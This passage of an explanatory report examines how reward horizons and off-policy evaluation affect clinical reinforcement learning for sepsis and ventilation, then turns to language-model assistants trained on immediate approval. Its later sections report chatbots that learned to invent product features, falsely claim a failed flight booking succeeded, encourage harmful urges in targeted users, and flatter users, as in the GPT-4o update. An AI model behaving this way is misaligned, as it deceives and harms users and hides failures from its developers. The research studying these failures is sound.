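At that first decision, the difference between survival and death counts for only about 0.015 points. A one-point change in the modified Apache score, which ranges over roughly 44 points, immediately counts for about 0.02 points. DeepVent has a 90-day measurement horizon, but early in treatment its training depends mostly on the next few vital signs.

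DeepVent's recommendations still stayed mostly within ranges that clinical studies support. Kondrup and colleagues attribute this to its learning algorithm, which is designed to give low values to treatments that are rare in the records. A more common algorithm without this safeguard often recommended breaths above 15 millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight. That is about twice the usual upper limit and in a range linked to lung injury and death.

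In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that mortality is a poor measure of ventilator treatment because it depends so much on the underlying disease. They worked with doctors to design a reward with three parts, all scored hourly. The policy earns up to one point for keeping seven measurements in safe ranges and loses one point for each hour the patient is on the ventilator. It also earns a bonus for *ventilator-free days*, usually counted within the first 28 days after ventilation begins.

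The safe-range score largely avoids the mistake in the trial of larger breaths because it sets upper as well as lower limits, even though oxygen levels account for half its weight. An oxygen saturation of 90% scores the same as 96%, and a saturation of 99% earns no points.

Some definitions of ventilator-free days also let a patient who dies score higher than one who survives. Some trials give zero to anyone who dies within the 28 days. Yousuf and colleagues instead count the days between leaving the ventilator and death, to distinguish patients who die after coming off it from those who die on it. Under their formula, a patient who leaves the ventilator on day 5 and dies on day 25 scores 20, while one who needs ten days of ventilation and survives scores 18. Harm after day 28 doesn't affect the score.

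Giving the bonus every hour also creates an incentive to prolong ventilation. Ten days of ventilation bring 240 bonuses of 18/28, or 154 points before weighting, compared with 99 points for five days. The hourly penalty counteracts this incentive, and the learned policy did assign lower values to longer episodes in the records.

Yousuf and colleagues compared their reward with others by checking whether patients who spent more time in the safe ranges also had higher estimated values. The correlation was 0.37 with their reward, 0.04 with a reward for safe ranges plus 100 points for survival or death, and −0.04 with a reward for survival alone. This confirms that a large final reward can mask the effect of the hourly ones. It doesn't show that the new reward is better for patients, because the test uses the same safe ranges that the reward is based on.

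### Which deaths should count?

*MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) compared outcome-only, process-only and mixed rewards on three treatment tasks, using records from 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 receiving dialysis. The outcome reward was 100 points for leaving intensive care alive and −100 for dying there. The process rewards were based on measurements such as the SOFA score or kidney function.

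They also tested their own method, medR, in which a language model writes the reward. This reward increases when a patient's condition improves, gives less weight to old measurements and subtracts a penalty for the intensity of treatment. The table shows the estimated value of each policy, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Training reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
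| Doctors' own treatment, for comparison | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Outcome only | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Process only | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
| Mixed | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
| medR, written by GPT-4 | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

The outcome-only policy did worst of the four learned policies for sepsis and ventilation. For dialysis, it nearly matched medR and did slightly better than the process-only and mixed policies, but the uncertainty in those results was too large to rank them.

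Xu and colleagues attribute the poor results for outcome rewards to noise, which can lead a policy to favour treatments that merely happened to precede survival. For a similar reason, they scored deaths in intensive care instead of deaths within 90 days. They argue that an agent should be judged only on outcomes it can control. If it loses points for a death 60 days after discharge, it may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging patients is a mistake.

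This is a reasonable concern when data are scarce, but it treats all late deaths as unrelated to the treatment. Deaths from a later accident or new infection that would have happened under any policy add noise, which tends to average out over many patients. But the reward needs to include a death caused by an early overdose that slowly destroyed the patient's kidneys. Ignoring both kinds of death makes training more stable by hiding the late harm. It also gives the policy the same 100 points for a patient who leaves intensive care alive but dies on the ward the next day as for one who recovers fully.

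The evaluation measures also favour rewards based on stability. To choose among candidate rewards, Xu and colleagues checked how well each one tracked a score that combined survival with the share of time the patient's SOFA score stayed close to its level on admission. As written, this formula gives no credit for an hour in which the SOFA score has improved well beyond that level. To produce the values in the table, they scored every policy with another reward, written by the language model DeepSeek-R1. These values measure how well each policy satisfies that reward and cannot be converted into lives saved.

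Xu and colleagues also warn that giving a point whenever blood pressure is in range would probably cause reward hacking. Their medR policies did recommend lower doses than policies trained on the standard rewards, but only medR penalizes treatment intensity. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of a dose penalty than about short and long horizons.

### Learning a reward from doctors' notes

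A reward based only on survival treats a patient who leaves hospital well the same as one who leaves with failing kidneys. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses discharge summaries, in which doctors describe how each patient responded and recovered, to try to capture the difference. A language model read the summaries and rated each stay from 1 (a rapid, possibly preventable death) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). In a sample of 150 stays, its ratings agreed with those of three doctors about as closely as the doctors' ratings agreed with one another.

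They then trained a neural network to give higher total rewards to stays with better ratings. The network scores every four-hour step, so the policy gets frequent feedback based on a judgement of the whole hospital stay. For comparison, they used the same algorithm to train policies on survival alone, on survival plus SOFA and lactate, and on survival plus an early warning score called NEWS2.

The table shows how the total reward for each of 25,370 stays correlated with three outcomes. A good reward should correlate negatively with death and positively with days free of organ support.

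| Reward | Death in hospital | Days without organ support | Vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from notes | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.30 |
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.15 |
| SOFA and lactate, plus survival | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| NEWS2, plus survival | −0.48 | 0.22 | −0.17 |

Tan and colleagues report that outcome-based rewards were associated with more aggressive treatment than the reward learned from notes. They base this on the finding that when doctors departed from the notes-based policy, they tended to give more fluids and vasopressors than it recommended, and that this tendency was weaker for the other policies. Departures from each of the main policies were associated with similar increases in deaths.

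This evidence is weaker than it may sound. If a policy recommends low doses, most departures from it will be towards higher doses, whatever the effect on patients. Doctors also give more of the drug to sicker patients, and adjusting for illness at the start of the stay doesn't account for patients who get worse later. Tan and colleagues describe the results as associations.

Still, the study is evidence against the idea that rewarding survival automatically makes a policy cautious. A policy earns no extra reward for achieving the same survival with less drug, whereas doctors may mention the complications of heavy treatment in their notes. But a discharge summary also covers a limited period, so it can't describe kidney failure that begins after the patient goes home.

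### From old records to patients

The largest recent study of this kind, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), examined when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a policy on the records of 3,608 patients and tested it on those of 10,217 others from 227 hospitals. The hourly reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

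The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. When doctors' decisions matched the recommendations, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment. The reward probably penalises norepinephrine, which would allow the policy to increase its reward by replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin. Vasopressin can reduce blood flow to the fingers, and none of the five parts of the reward measures that.

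The result also depended on the horizon and the reward. When γ was lowered from 0.99 to 0.95, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 hours to 20, the reduction in the odds of death was 9% and no longer statistically significant. The association also lost significance with two-hour time steps, or when every part of the reward had equal weight. The finding is therefore fragile, and these checks don't show that the longer horizon saves lives.

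Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test the policy on new patients, and they call for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor interviewed by CHEST Physician, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. She does accept that it supports starting vasopressin earlier, which she says guidelines already favour.

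No prospective trial of the policies described here appears to have reported patient outcomes by late 2026. Yousuf and colleagues planned a prospective study in hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland for 2025. A September 2026 review, *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, describes most AI models for intensive care as still in development or validation. A November review, *Precision medicine in sepsis*, notes that mortality was lower among patients whose treatment matched what the AI Clinician would have recommended, but that this does not show that following its recommendations improves outcomes.

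In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors respond to such advice. They first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations improved on doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 critical care doctors six complex decisions to make. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. Doctors can therefore catch some of a policy's mistakes, but the experiment measured their choices, not patient outcomes.

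No study has shown that a policy trained on short-term rewards harmed patients. The experiments show that different rewards produce different recommendations for patients in old records, but the pattern is inconsistent. Drudi and colleagues' pressure penalty led to more high doses of vasopressors, but the AI Clinician, rewarded only for 90-day survival, also recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. Raghu and colleagues' policy recommended vasopressors sparingly despite its short-term rewards, while Lu and colleagues' short-term policies recommended them for the least ill patients far more often than doctors did. Most of the sepsis policies also learned from the records of a single Boston hospital. Gottesman and colleagues' warning remains plausible, mainly because of drug trials such as the one of 546C88, but nobody has tested it on patients.

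## How can a treatment policy be tested for late harm?

Before a learned policy is used on patients, researchers usually test it by off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how patients would have fared under it. The standard method relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. Such patients are scarce, especially among those treated longest.

### Reweighting old records

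Suppose doctors give a heavy dose of norepinephrine to one in five patients in a certain state, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Only the patients who got the heavy dose show what the policy would do, so the evaluation counts each of them five times. This is *importance weighting*. A record with n decisions gets the weight

w = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ)/μ(aₙ|sₙ)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and μ(a|s) is the probability that the doctors do. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the recorded returns.

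If the policy always picks the same dose in a given state, a record's weight falls to zero as soon as the doctor gives a different dose. Suppose the doctors give the policy's dose half the time at each step. After 10 steps, only one record in 1,024 still matches the policy, and that record has a weight of 1,024.

The *effective sample size* estimates how many equally weighted patients would give an equally reliable answer. A common formula is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each patient's weight. If 100 patients each have a weight of 1 and one more has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, because that one patient has half the total weight.

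Gottesman and colleagues report that for one sepsis policy, a cohort of 3,855 patients shrank to an effective sample of a few dozen. With 36 patients and a death rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. In the invented hospital, 5 in 100 patients lose their kidneys under the cautious policy and 12 in 100 under the heavy-handed one. At those rates, 36 patients would produce about two cases under the first policy and four under the second, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

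The table shows how many of 3,855 records would still match at different rates of agreement, if every record had the same number of decisions.

| Agreement at each step | 10 decisions | 18 decisions (three days, four-hour steps) | 72 decisions (three days, one-hour steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 414 | 69 | 0 |
| 95% | 2,308 | 1,531 | 96 |

A short record of decisions is sometimes enough to evaluate a late outcome. Brant and colleagues' records stopped 48 hours after sepsis began but included survival at 90 days, so a patient's treatment would have to match the policy for only about 12 decisions. Harm that builds up with continued treatment is harder to evaluate because only long records can show it. If the policy and the recorded treatment agree on 80% of decisions, about 26% of one-day records match throughout, but fewer than 2% of three-day records do. The evaluation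 therefore excludes almost all the patients who had the most norepinephrine. Weighting can correct for this on average, but only by relying heavily on the few who remain.

Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from old records is most reliable for refining what doctors already do. If a policy departs sharply from normal practice, the records contain few patients who were treated as it recommends. Such a policy is also the most likely to cause a harm that doctors haven't seen before.

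Another method, *fitted Q-evaluation*, avoids the need for whole records to match. It trains a model to estimate the new policy's return from each state and action, by moving each estimate towards

r + γq(s′, the action the new policy would take in s′)

One method of testing a policy on past records can use every recorded step, but its estimates for actions that doctors rarely took are guesses. VentPilot, a learned policy for ventilator settings published in October 2026, scored higher by this method than the doctors' own decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that patients whose care resembled the policy's recommendations had more ventilator-free days: 5.0 more among 283 patients in Seoul and 3.1 more among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Nobody had assigned these patients to the policy, so the difference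 could reflect how ill they were.

### When the records get the order wrong

Longer time steps leave fewer decisions to match, but they can also distort the records. Doctors measure and treat patients at irregular times, and researchers usually regroup the data into regular windows before training. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed used regrouped data.

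Suppose a patient's blood glucose jumps at 13:10 and a doctor raises the insulin dose at 13:24. If the data are grouped into four-hour windows, both events fall in the window from noon to 16:00. If researchers pair the dose with the average glucose in that window, the average includes readings taken after the dose, which could not have influenced the doctor. Frost and colleagues cite researchers who recently warned of this error, known as *look-ahead bias*. The recommended fix is to pair each dose with measurements from the previous window. But then it would look as if the doctor raised the dose in response to the morning's normal readings and the glucose jumped afterward.

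Frost and colleagues tested how often grouping patient records into time windows makes a treatment appear to come before the reading that prompted it. In the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, they identified abnormal glucose readings that a doctor had responded to by changing the dose, typically within 8 to 14 minutes. Grouping reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of these pairs, and wider windows reversed more. Averaging the readings also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose. Sepsis researchers commonly use four-hour windows too, so a collapse in blood pressure that led a doctor to give norepinephrine could appear in their data as a result of the drug.

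Frost and colleagues then measured the consequences in a simulated trial. They used a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator in place of animal studies for some insulin systems. A moderately skilled program acted as the doctor, adjusting insulin at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers used its records from 18 of the patients to train three learning algorithms, 50 times each, on original and regrouped versions of the data. They tested the resulting policies on six patients not used in training, in episodes of up to 48 hours.

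| Training data | Performance in the simulator | Forecast by fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Original timing | Two of the three algorithms clearly beat the simulated doctor | Fairly accurate |
| Split into 10-minute decisions | No improvement on the doctor, except a modest one for one algorithm | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour windows | No improvement on the doctor | Much too high |
| Four-hour windows | All three algorithms did worse than the doctor | Much too high |

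The third algorithm imitates the doctor, so it had little room to do better. Policies trained on four-hour windows did up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timing. Fitted Q-evaluation learned from the same distorted records, so for the regrouped data it forecast returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. A hospital that relied on these forecasts could start a trial of a policy that was worse than its doctors.

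The simulator exaggerates the problem in some ways. It records only a few facts about each patient, and the timing of decisions is random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The trial scored only glucose control over two days, so it doesn't measure late harm, but it shows that off-policy evaluation can be badly wrong even about early outcomes. That is some reason to doubt Sun and Tang's finding in favour of shorter steps for sepsis, which relied on off-policy evaluation.

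### The evidence ladder

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) sets out six stages of evidence between a learned policy and its routine use. The first four rely mainly on old records and expert judgement. The right-hand column below applies the six stages to a harm that appears after a patient goes home.

| Stage | What researchers check | Can it reveal harm after discharge? |
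|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Whether the states, actions and rewards make clinical sense | No, but experts may notice that the reward ignores it |
| Identification | Whether old records can support the comparison | No, but it can show that follow-up data are missing |
| Estimation | How the policy would do, by several off-policy methods | Only if the records follow patients home and enough of them match |
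| Stress testing | Whether the result survives other rewards, hospitals and patient groups | Under the same conditions as estimation |
| Prospective study | Whether the policy helps in practice | Yes, if it changes treatment and follow-up lasts long enough |
| Monitoring after launch | Whether the benefit lasts | Yes, if the hospital tracks discharged patients and has a fair comparison |

A randomised trial with follow-up is the most reliable way to find a late harm. In the invented hospital, a trial with about 245 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between kidney failure rates of 5% and 12%, provided it checked patients' kidneys after day 10. Finding 245 patients in old records whose treatment matched the policy throughout would take about 250,000 records, if each patient had 10 decisions and each decision had a 50% chance of matching. A silent trial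 is also a prospective study, but doctors don't see the software's recommendations, so it can reveal technical faults but not effects on patients.

Monitoring can reveal harms too rare or too slow for a trial to detect, but it often has no control group. If kidney failures rise after launch, the cause could be the policy or a change in the patients the hospital admits. Doctors may also reject or modify the policy's recommendations. Zhao advises studies to record how often they do so, because the treatment patients receive depends on both the doctor and the software.

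Zhao also says that sensitivity to the reward should be "a primary analysis rather than a minor ablation". If a small change in the reward produces a very different policy, researchers have found a problem with the reward and should not simply pick the policy that scores best. One useful check for late harm is to vary when scoring stops. The invented hospital's heavy-handed policy looks better at hour 72, but a reward that counted kidney failures up to day 10 could reverse the ranking. Zhao warns against treating absolute clinical prohibitions as large penalties, since training can trade a penalty against other rewards.

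### The vasopressin study

Kalimouttou and colleagues' vasopressin study linked agreement with a learned rule to 19% lower odds of death in hospital. Its testing was more extensive than most because it included outside hospitals and several stress tests.

*ABC’S of AI*, a 2026 critique that uses the study as its example, reports that the reward gave −20 for a death and +1 for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose. It points out that small repeated rewards can add up and distort the policy. The discount factor makes this easier because it shrinks later penalties. If a patient dies at hour 120, the penalty is worth only about 6 points at the first decision, so six early reductions in norepinephrine would offset it. The mortality result lost significance under equal reward weights, which is a central finding by Zhao's standard.

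The critique also suggests testing discount factors of 0.5 to 0.7 to separate immediate effects from long-term ones. With hourly steps, these would limit the effective horizon to two or three hours. The test could show whether the rule depends on the long horizon, but a policy trained this way would learn almost nothing about later deaths.

Off-policy evaluation estimated the rule's advantage over the doctors at 31 reward points, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 52. Among 628 patients from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, the estimated advantage was 15 points, but the interval was −48 to 129. Even when doctors started vasopressin in patients for whom the rule recommended it, they started it in the hour the rule recommended only 14% of the time.

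The mortality result assumes that the analysis adjusted for everything that affected both treatment and survival. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an *E-value* of 1.46, meaning that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if, after their adjustments, it had a risk ratio of at least 1.46 with both agreement with the rule and death. By the same formula, risk ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to remove statistical significance. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors treated that source, and either could plausibly have an effect that large. Kalimouttou and colleagues also note that earlier vasopressin may be a sign of more vigilant care.

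They ran two checks for hidden bias. One tested whether agreement with the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, which no treatment should affect. The other tested a blanket policy of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began, which they did not expect to affect mortality. Neither showed a significant association, but the first had an odds ratio of 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44, so it could not rule out a bias as large as the apparent benefit.

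The study could not have found harm after discharge, because its outcome was death in hospital and the records did not cover survivors' later thinking or physical function. Agreement with the rule was also associated with about half the odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support, which is encouraging but open to the same objections.

### Randomised trials by late 2026

In November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* reported a randomised trial in which starting vasopressin earlier improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. This appears to be the VASSPR trial. According to a University of Aberdeen listing, VASSPR randomised clusters of patients to a lower or higher threshold for adding vasopressin, then switched each cluster to the other threshold. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* gives an enrolment of 2,050 and a lower threshold of 0.1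 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. The learned rule typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20, and doctors in the records at 0.37. The main outcome was death within 28 days, but Syfrah's copy of the registration also lists deaths within 90 days, which would include many that occur after discharge.

The trial weakens the simplest explanation for the learned rule's apparent success, that earlier vasopressin saves lives, but it did not test the rule itself, which also uses lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began. The trial could still have missed a modest benefit. If 40% of patients die with the higher threshold, a 19% reduction in the odds of death would lower that to about 35%. A trial of 2,050 patients would have about a 64% chance of detecting this difference, and clustering would reduce that chance further.

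Learned rules for sepsis drugs and ventilator settings still appear to have no results from randomised trials, and new rules are still being learned from old patient records. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, published in August 2026, presents a rule for giving steroids and describes it as a source of hypotheses to be tested in prospective trials. The rule makes one decision a day, which leaves fewer decisions to match against the records, but the paper acknowledges that daily decisions can miss a rapid deterioration.

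Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three tested their policies in a prospective human trial, one of them on insulin for diabetes. Two others used simulators, and the remaining 45 relied only on old records. Randomised experiments are more common for health apps, where an algorithm might decide when to send a reminder to exercise. Some of these experiments re-randomise each person at every decision, which provides a lot of data quickly. But Zhao notes that they often measure only the immediate response, such as whether the person goes for a walk, and not whether their health improves in the long run.

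## What happens when an assistant is rewarded for immediate approval?

The developer of an assistant usually can't see what happens after a conversation, and has only the conversation and somebody's opinion of it to judge by. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes several answers to the same request, and a rater picks the best. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices, and then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The rater judges an answer on reading it, before anyone has acted on it. The rater can tell at that point whether the answer is clear, but the value of advice depends on what happens to the person who takes it, which the rater can only predict.

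A reward based on blood pressure also relies on a forecast, but when the reward is immediate approval, the assistant writes the text that the rater uses to make the forecast. The assistant can raise its score by giving better advice or by making the same advice sound better, and training reinforces whichever works.

### A chatbot that recommends the wrong television

Liang and colleagues measured how much approval and benefit can differ. They built three settings, in which a chatbot helps a customer shop online, choose a restaurant or pick an online course. The customer considers three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot has the full details, but the customer has to ask about the features. One feature is essential, such as 8K resolution in a television.

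Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation, and 1,200 scenarios for testing. In training, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the rater in place of people. It played the customer, made a decision, and then chose the more satisfactory of two shops' chatbots. Two much smaller models, now dated, played the chatbot.

They then scored the decision by its *utility* to the customer:

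- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the purchase lacks the essential feature
- the lowest price of any suitable option, divided by the price paid, if the purchase has the feature

In one scenario, two televisions have 8K resolution, one at $1,438 and the other at $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the other scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings correctly named both televisions. It then recommended a third, at $1,010, and said that it also had 8K resolution, although the listing gave no resolution. The customer bought the third television.

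The table shows averages for one of the small models in the shopping setting, with satisfaction converted to the same scale as utility, from −1 to 1. PPO generates and scores new answers throughout training, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
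| PPO, ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell below zero. An average utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed, since no purchase can score below −1. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings.

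Training on immediate ratings also hurt performance outside shopping. One model, trained only on shopping conversations, was tested on whether it could tell if an answer contained invented facts. It was right 57% of the time before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings, and 58% after training on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

Liang and colleagues also tested two chatbots with 200 people. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used the one trained with simulated outcomes. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

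| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. Those ratings correlated with utility for the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes, but not significantly for the one trained on first ratings. Training on the ratings had therefore made them less informative, as Goodhart's law predicts.

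The human study confirms that people can be satisfied with advice that fails them, but it provides little evidence about long delays. Participants typically finished in about five minutes, and they were shopping for an assigned requirement, not for themselves. The evidence that the language model can stand in for human raters is also limited. Its preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but with so few scenarios, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 70%.

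### Does simulated hindsight remove the incentive?

The remedy, called *hindsight simulation*, uses a language model to predict what happens after the customer's decision, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution. The rater sees this simulated outcome before judging the conversation, so the reward reflects later effects without the developer having to wait for them.

Liang and colleagues justify the method by comparing two averages:

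- foresight value = expected utility, given what the user believes after the conversation
- hindsight value = expected utility, given what the simulator predicts

The assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but it cannot raise the hindsight value that way if the simulator's predictions don't depend on what the assistant said. The developer can arrange this by putting only the facts and the user's decision in the simulator's prompt, not the conversation.

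For an example where this condition fails, suppose 30% of cheap televisions with no stated resolution have 8K. The rater gives 1 for a cheap set with 8K, −1 for a cheap set without it, and 0.7 for a more expensive set that definitely has it. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know the cheap set's resolution, the customer buys the more expensive one. If it claims that the cheap set has 8K, the customer buys the cheap one.

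| Simulator's estimate that the cheap set has 8K | Average score for the false claim | Score for the honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, correct | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| 60%, wrong for reasons unrelated to the chatbot | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 90%, because the simulator read the false claim and accepted it | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 90%, wrong for reasons unrelated to the chatbot | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If the simulator treats the chatbot's claims as true, the false claim gets a higher reward than the honest answer, and the method has the same fault as an ordinary rating. Liang and colleagues are right that the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort an independent simulation. But the bottom row shows that it can still gain by steering customers towards products that the simulator overrates.

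One experiment tested how accurate the simulator has to be by replacing its large language model with the much smaller model used for the chatbot. With PPO, average utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings, so a fairly weak simulator was good enough in this shop. The experiment did not test the simulator's independence from the chatbot, because two copies of a model can work from different information. No reported experiment lets the simulator read the chatbot's claims, so the case for independence rests on argument alone.

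A developer can easily keep the simulator independent of the assistant when a list of product features is enough to answer the user's question. But if a user asks whether to leave her partner, the simulator would have to get its information about him from the conversation, and the assistant's replies may already have changed how she describes him. The developer could give the simulator only her opening message, but then it would have less information about her situation.

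Even when a simulation is accurate and independent, the rater can judge only the outcomes it shows. In another of the scenarios, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $770 and $950. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes said that only the $950 model had them, and the customer bought it. If the customer later learns only that the racks adjust, the purchase looks like a success. A rater would need to see the $770 model's details to notice the mistake.

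The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that showing the rater N further steps leaves out no more than

γ^(N+1) × (largest reward − smallest reward) / (1 − γ)

of the difference in utility between two choices. With daily steps and γ = 0.99, 90 days of simulated life could leave out up to 40% of the largest possible difference, and it would take about 300 days to bring this down to 5%. A simulator can predict a television's resolution, but a year of somebody's marriage is another matter.

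### Training on users' own feedback

Developers can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Users are even easier to influence than paid raters, because the assistant can learn about each user during the conversation and tell them what they want to hear.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration with simulated users. They repeatedly let a small chatbot talk to the users, collected ratings and used them to retrain it. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give the chatbot lower ratings if it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go.

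In another task, users asked for support with harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of these users included hints that they were gullible, but the effect did not depend on those hints.

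A harm that affects only 2% of users is hard to see in an average. On standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery), this chatbot scored no worse than before training. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking.

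These results came from training with a horizon of only one or two steps. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable for the harm to increase significantly. The experiments had no real users, so they show what training can do when some people reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how many people would.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

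The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it acknowledges that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user test had much the same weakness as the reward, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a flattering model can do well on all three.

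This is evidence from a real product, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI gave no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs ratings.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That would help only if people eventually become less satisfied with flattery.

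### What researchers have inferred from single conversations

Most experiments on flattery measure people's reactions straight after one conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by measuring how often assistants take the user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other readers had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

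They then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it in an eight-turn chat. One group talked to a chatbot that affirmed what they had done, and the other to one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people in the affirmed group felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the chatbot more, and said they were more likely to return to it.

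In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply to it. Telling participants that the reply came from a person made them rate it more highly, but did not significantly change its effect on their judgement of the conflict. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

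These effects are hard to attribute to flattery alone because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group. They left it out because readers often took neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may come from people becoming more self-critical when the chatbot disapproved. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than one with a neutral chatbot did. Blame and perspective-taking are different measures from willingness to apologise, so the two results can both be right.

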